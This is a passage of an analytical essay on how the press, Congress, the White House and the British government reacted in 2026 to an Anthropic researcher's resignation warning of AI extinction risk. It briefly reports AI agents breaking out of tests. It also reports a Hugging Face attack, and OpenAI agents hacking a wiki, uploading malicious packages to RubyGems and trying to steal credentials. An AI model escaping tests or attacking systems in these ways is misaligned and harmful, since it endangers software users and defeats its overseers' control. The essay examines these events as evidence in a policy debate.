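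The letter drew a modest response compared with what followed in September. Its request was moderate and technical, and headline writers would have had to explain "pacing".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and said that this was not a marketing stunt.

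Coxon left Anthropic after four months. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he explained that employees' shares begin to vest after six months, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His decision to leave two months before he would have received his first shares is good evidence that he was sincere. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had accused OpenAI as well, and his posts could have lowered the value of those shares.

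Coxon was a whistleblower only in a loose sense, because he revealed no hidden wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would under pressure. He also thought his colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China.

Reporters could make Coxon sound more or less authoritative without writing anything false. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) introduced him as someone who said he had spent three years doing research at the two companies, while Axios' *The AI twilight zone* called him "a low-level Anthropic employee for all of four months".

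#### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, a third researcher, Samuel Marks, said that people with such beliefs kept building AI because of commercial incentives and because they believed less responsible developers would otherwise get there first.

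Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed with him, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software engineering blog. A few days later, two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, said they were leaving to work for METR.

Hubinger, Benton and Marks are excellent sources on what people in the labs believe, because they were describing themselves and their colleagues. They add much less evidence about extinction itself, because they had probably read many of the same papers as Coxon and talked to the same people.

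A reader could dismiss Coxon as too junior to know, but it was harder to dismiss support from Hubinger, whose job was to work on the problem he said nobody had solved. Axios reported that some people read his post as a blunder and others as fear-based marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares.

#### More views than senior people had

| Person | Position | Left | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Head of an OpenAI safety team | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
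| Mrinank Sharma | Head of an Anthropic safety team | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, four months at Anthropic | September 2026 | 142 million in about 36 hours |

By 13 September, Coxon's total had reached 169 million views, roughly 28 times Leike's. Over similar periods, Coxon had more than 140 times as many views as Sharma, who had also warned that the world was in peril. Leike and Sharma had both led teams and were better placed than Coxon to judge their companies' safety work. Seniority evidently didn't determine how far a warning spread, just as citation counts hadn't determined which AI researchers newspapers mentioned.

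These figures count views, and one person can account for several. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X's counter doesn't measure how many people saw a post. The difference between Coxon and the others is far too large to come from repeat views alone, but nobody knows how many people read his warning or believed it.

#### Reactions in Congress

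By the following afternoon, politicians from both parties had responded. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses beating China, drew the most attention. Axios quotes him calling the risks "dangerous and frightening" and reports that he thought guardrails were needed, while Lichtenberg reports that he called the risk "scary as hell".

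Bernie Sanders pointed out that AI's builders admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Casar called for hearings. Both had already announced their work on a ban, so Coxon hadn't changed their minds. Cruz's remark is more informative because it went against his usual position, though he didn't say he would support Sanders's bill.

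The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which years of hearings had not done. This overstates how new such an alliance was, because Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had jointly proposed licensing powerful AI models in September 2023.

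Critics thought Congress was listening without acting. Common Dreams quotes Paul Williams, who runs a think tank, as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology, which Cruz chairs, had no hearings on AI scheduled for the next four months. The empty calendar is weak evidence by itself, because Senate committees often announce hearings only a week ahead, but it does show that a frightened quotation commits a senator to very little.

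### Why did Coxon's warning travel so far?

Coxon's warning was easier to believe because some of what Coxon described had already happened. When Hinton left Google, rogue AI agents were hypothetical. By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests, and METR had described the Hugging Face attack in detail less than two weeks before Coxon resigned. Models had also become much better at hacking and at working without help.

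Anger over data centres made politicians more willing to listen to the warning. Lichtenberg cites polls in which public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict construction. Politicians who had heard from angry voters all summer could criticise AI companies with little political risk.

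This explains the response in Congress better than it explains the views on X. Someone who resents a higher electricity bill may enjoy seeing an insider accuse the industry without believing that AI will kill anyone. If data centres mattered as much as Lichtenberg suggests, members of Congress from districts with disputes over their construction should have responded to Coxon more often than other members. A researcher could check this by comparing members' public statements.

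Support from colleagues also helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other factors. Axios reports that Hubinger's post made the warning "vastly more explosive". But Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within about a day, and his colleagues replied during that day, so the view counts don't measure how much attention the replies added.

All three conditions were already present when the July letter was published, six weeks before Coxon resigned. The Hugging Face disclosure had been made, most Americans opposed data centres, and the signatories were insiders, some of them famous. These conditions help to explain why September 2026 was unlike 2023, but they can't by themselves explain why one junior researcher had a greater effect than 1,100 of his peers.

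Coxon said that people might die soon, while the letter asked for tools. He was also a single, named person who had just quit his job, and readers follow a story like that more easily than a list. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out after the letter, and the letter may have prepared reporters to take the next warning seriously.

Chance and copying probably explain some of the gap, since X shows people more of what others are already sharing. Nobody can test this by releasing the same post again, but Sharma's warning, seven months earlier, was similar enough to Coxon's to suggest that the quality of the argument did not determine how widely each one spread.

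### The dispute in the press

Some commentators thought reporters had lost their judgement. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) wrote that people "without the experience, wisdom, or credentials" were making a completely unsubstantiated claim. He mentioned that Coxon was 27 and Hubinger 29, and that AI researchers are not historians or sociologists. He also asked why they had only now noticed, after years of high pay, that their employers were unethical.

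Bode is partly right about expertise. Training language models doesn't teach anybody to forecast the fate of civilisation, and Gary Marcus made a similar objection without the insults. But youth is a poor reason to reject a claim that Hinton, who was 78, also made. Bode also described Coxon as believing that software could soon gain "full human-level awareness". In the posts that the Associated Press quotes, Coxon describes systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". An AI could do both without being aware of anything, so Bode was partly answering a claim that Coxon had not made in those posts.

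Bode accepted that criminals might use AI to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and he found the new speed of automated hacking frightening. His main complaint was that the press wrote about extinction and hardly mentioned corruption or the weakening of American regulators. A reporter could agree with that complaint and still think Coxon worth quoting.

Futrelle, writing in The Nation on the same day, took the summer's incidents as proof that the time for denial had passed. He compared them to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one can expect more. Reporters and researchers had kept finding other cases. OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German wiki and reached RubyGems, a code repository that programmers worldwide rely on. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages there and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

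The comparison supports the conclusion that agents misbehave more often than companies first admit, but it doesn't show that misbehaving agents will lead to extinction. Futrelle relied for that claim on people such as Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra knows far more than most people about what those agents did, but nobody can say where the halfway point to an AI takeover lies, because nobody has seen one.

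Futrelle's headline called his opponents "AI risk deniers", which recalls climate denial and implies a scientific consensus on extinction risk, though none exists. Bode's "hysteria" suggests the opposite consensus. Both labels imply whom readers should trust but give no reason.

By 22 September, columnists were writing about the argument itself. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained in The Irish Times that coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". In 2023 the same newspaper had run a column with a headline about doomsday merchants. The later headline treats the matter as an open question, but columnists differ in their opinions, so two headlines can't establish that the newspaper's position had changed.

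In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast interviews with AI researchers are widely followed in the industry, wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

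Patel's new forecast makes warnings about superintelligence more urgent, but it concerns when such systems will arrive, not how likely they are to kill people, so an optimist about safety could accept all of it. It is still a more useful endorsement than a signature, because Patel said what he used to think and what evidence changed his mind.

### What governments did in the autumn of 2026

President Trump was dismissive at first, telling the United Nations in September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke there a few hours later and offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up one set of global standards for frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

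#### The White House accord

On 27 September Trump had a private dinner with Amodei, after weeks of public disagreement over how seriously the government should take the warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday* (2026). Two days later he invited the heads of the largest AI companies to lunch. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. Musk had called for slower development and Huang had played down the danger, so the lunch included both views. The guests named in the article were all executives or politicians, with no university scientist or outside evaluator.

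Trump and the executives signed a voluntary accord that day. Each company agreed to set up robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and form a board committee to read the results. Signatories included Amodei, Huang, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord states that it may one day make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

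*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Amodei had certainly gained a hearing, but it is less clear that Trump believed him, because Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. Executives could sign the accord whether they feared extinction or thought the fear silly, since it didn't require them to slow down. Amodei was still asking for a law two months later.

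#### Burnham and the letter from AISI

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. He was unusually open about whom he had relied on. The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows him reading aloud from a letter he had received from AISI the day before. He said he had also talked to other leaders and people in the labs, and had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. Two days earlier he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis.

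AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read those words to the committee. But in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a press release from the same day, he says without that caveat that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Doocy had similarly dropped the conditions from Yudkowsky's warning when he repeated it in 2023. This time a prime minister had shortened the words of his own government's specialists, and anyone could compare the two versions because he had published the letter.

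Burnham's sources were also not fully independent of each other. AISI tests models that the labs choose to share, and the labs' leaders told Burnham about the same models. He also had some evidence from outside the labs. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham believed the warnings enough to act on some of them. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI first on the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027. The Budget had added £500 million to test frontier models and protect against cyberattacks. He asked the labs to be open about risks and to let independent experts check their work, but announced no law requiring either. His government had rejected the superintelligence ban that more than 70 MPs and peers requested in September. AISI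 had more influence on him than the campaigners did, perhaps because it worked for him and did not ask for a ban.

#### The NSA and the labs' cryptography research

American officials reportedly took their most forceful step without a public warning. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

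VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, similarly reports that the labs privately told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. He says the Trump administration asked them to pause, though it is unclear whether all of them did. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

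The two reports may not be independent, because their unnamed sources may be the same people. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause. The discovery behind the story is less in doubt. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that newer encryption standards did not have them.

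If the reports of a pause are right, officials were privately restraining some AI after publicly refusing to do so. The labs' private talks with the administration began in the summer, before Coxon resigned, so his posts can't have started them. The government could also judge this danger for itself, because the NSA employs mathematicians who can check whether a code is weak. By contrast, a senator who hears that AI may kill everyone has to decide whether to trust Hubinger.
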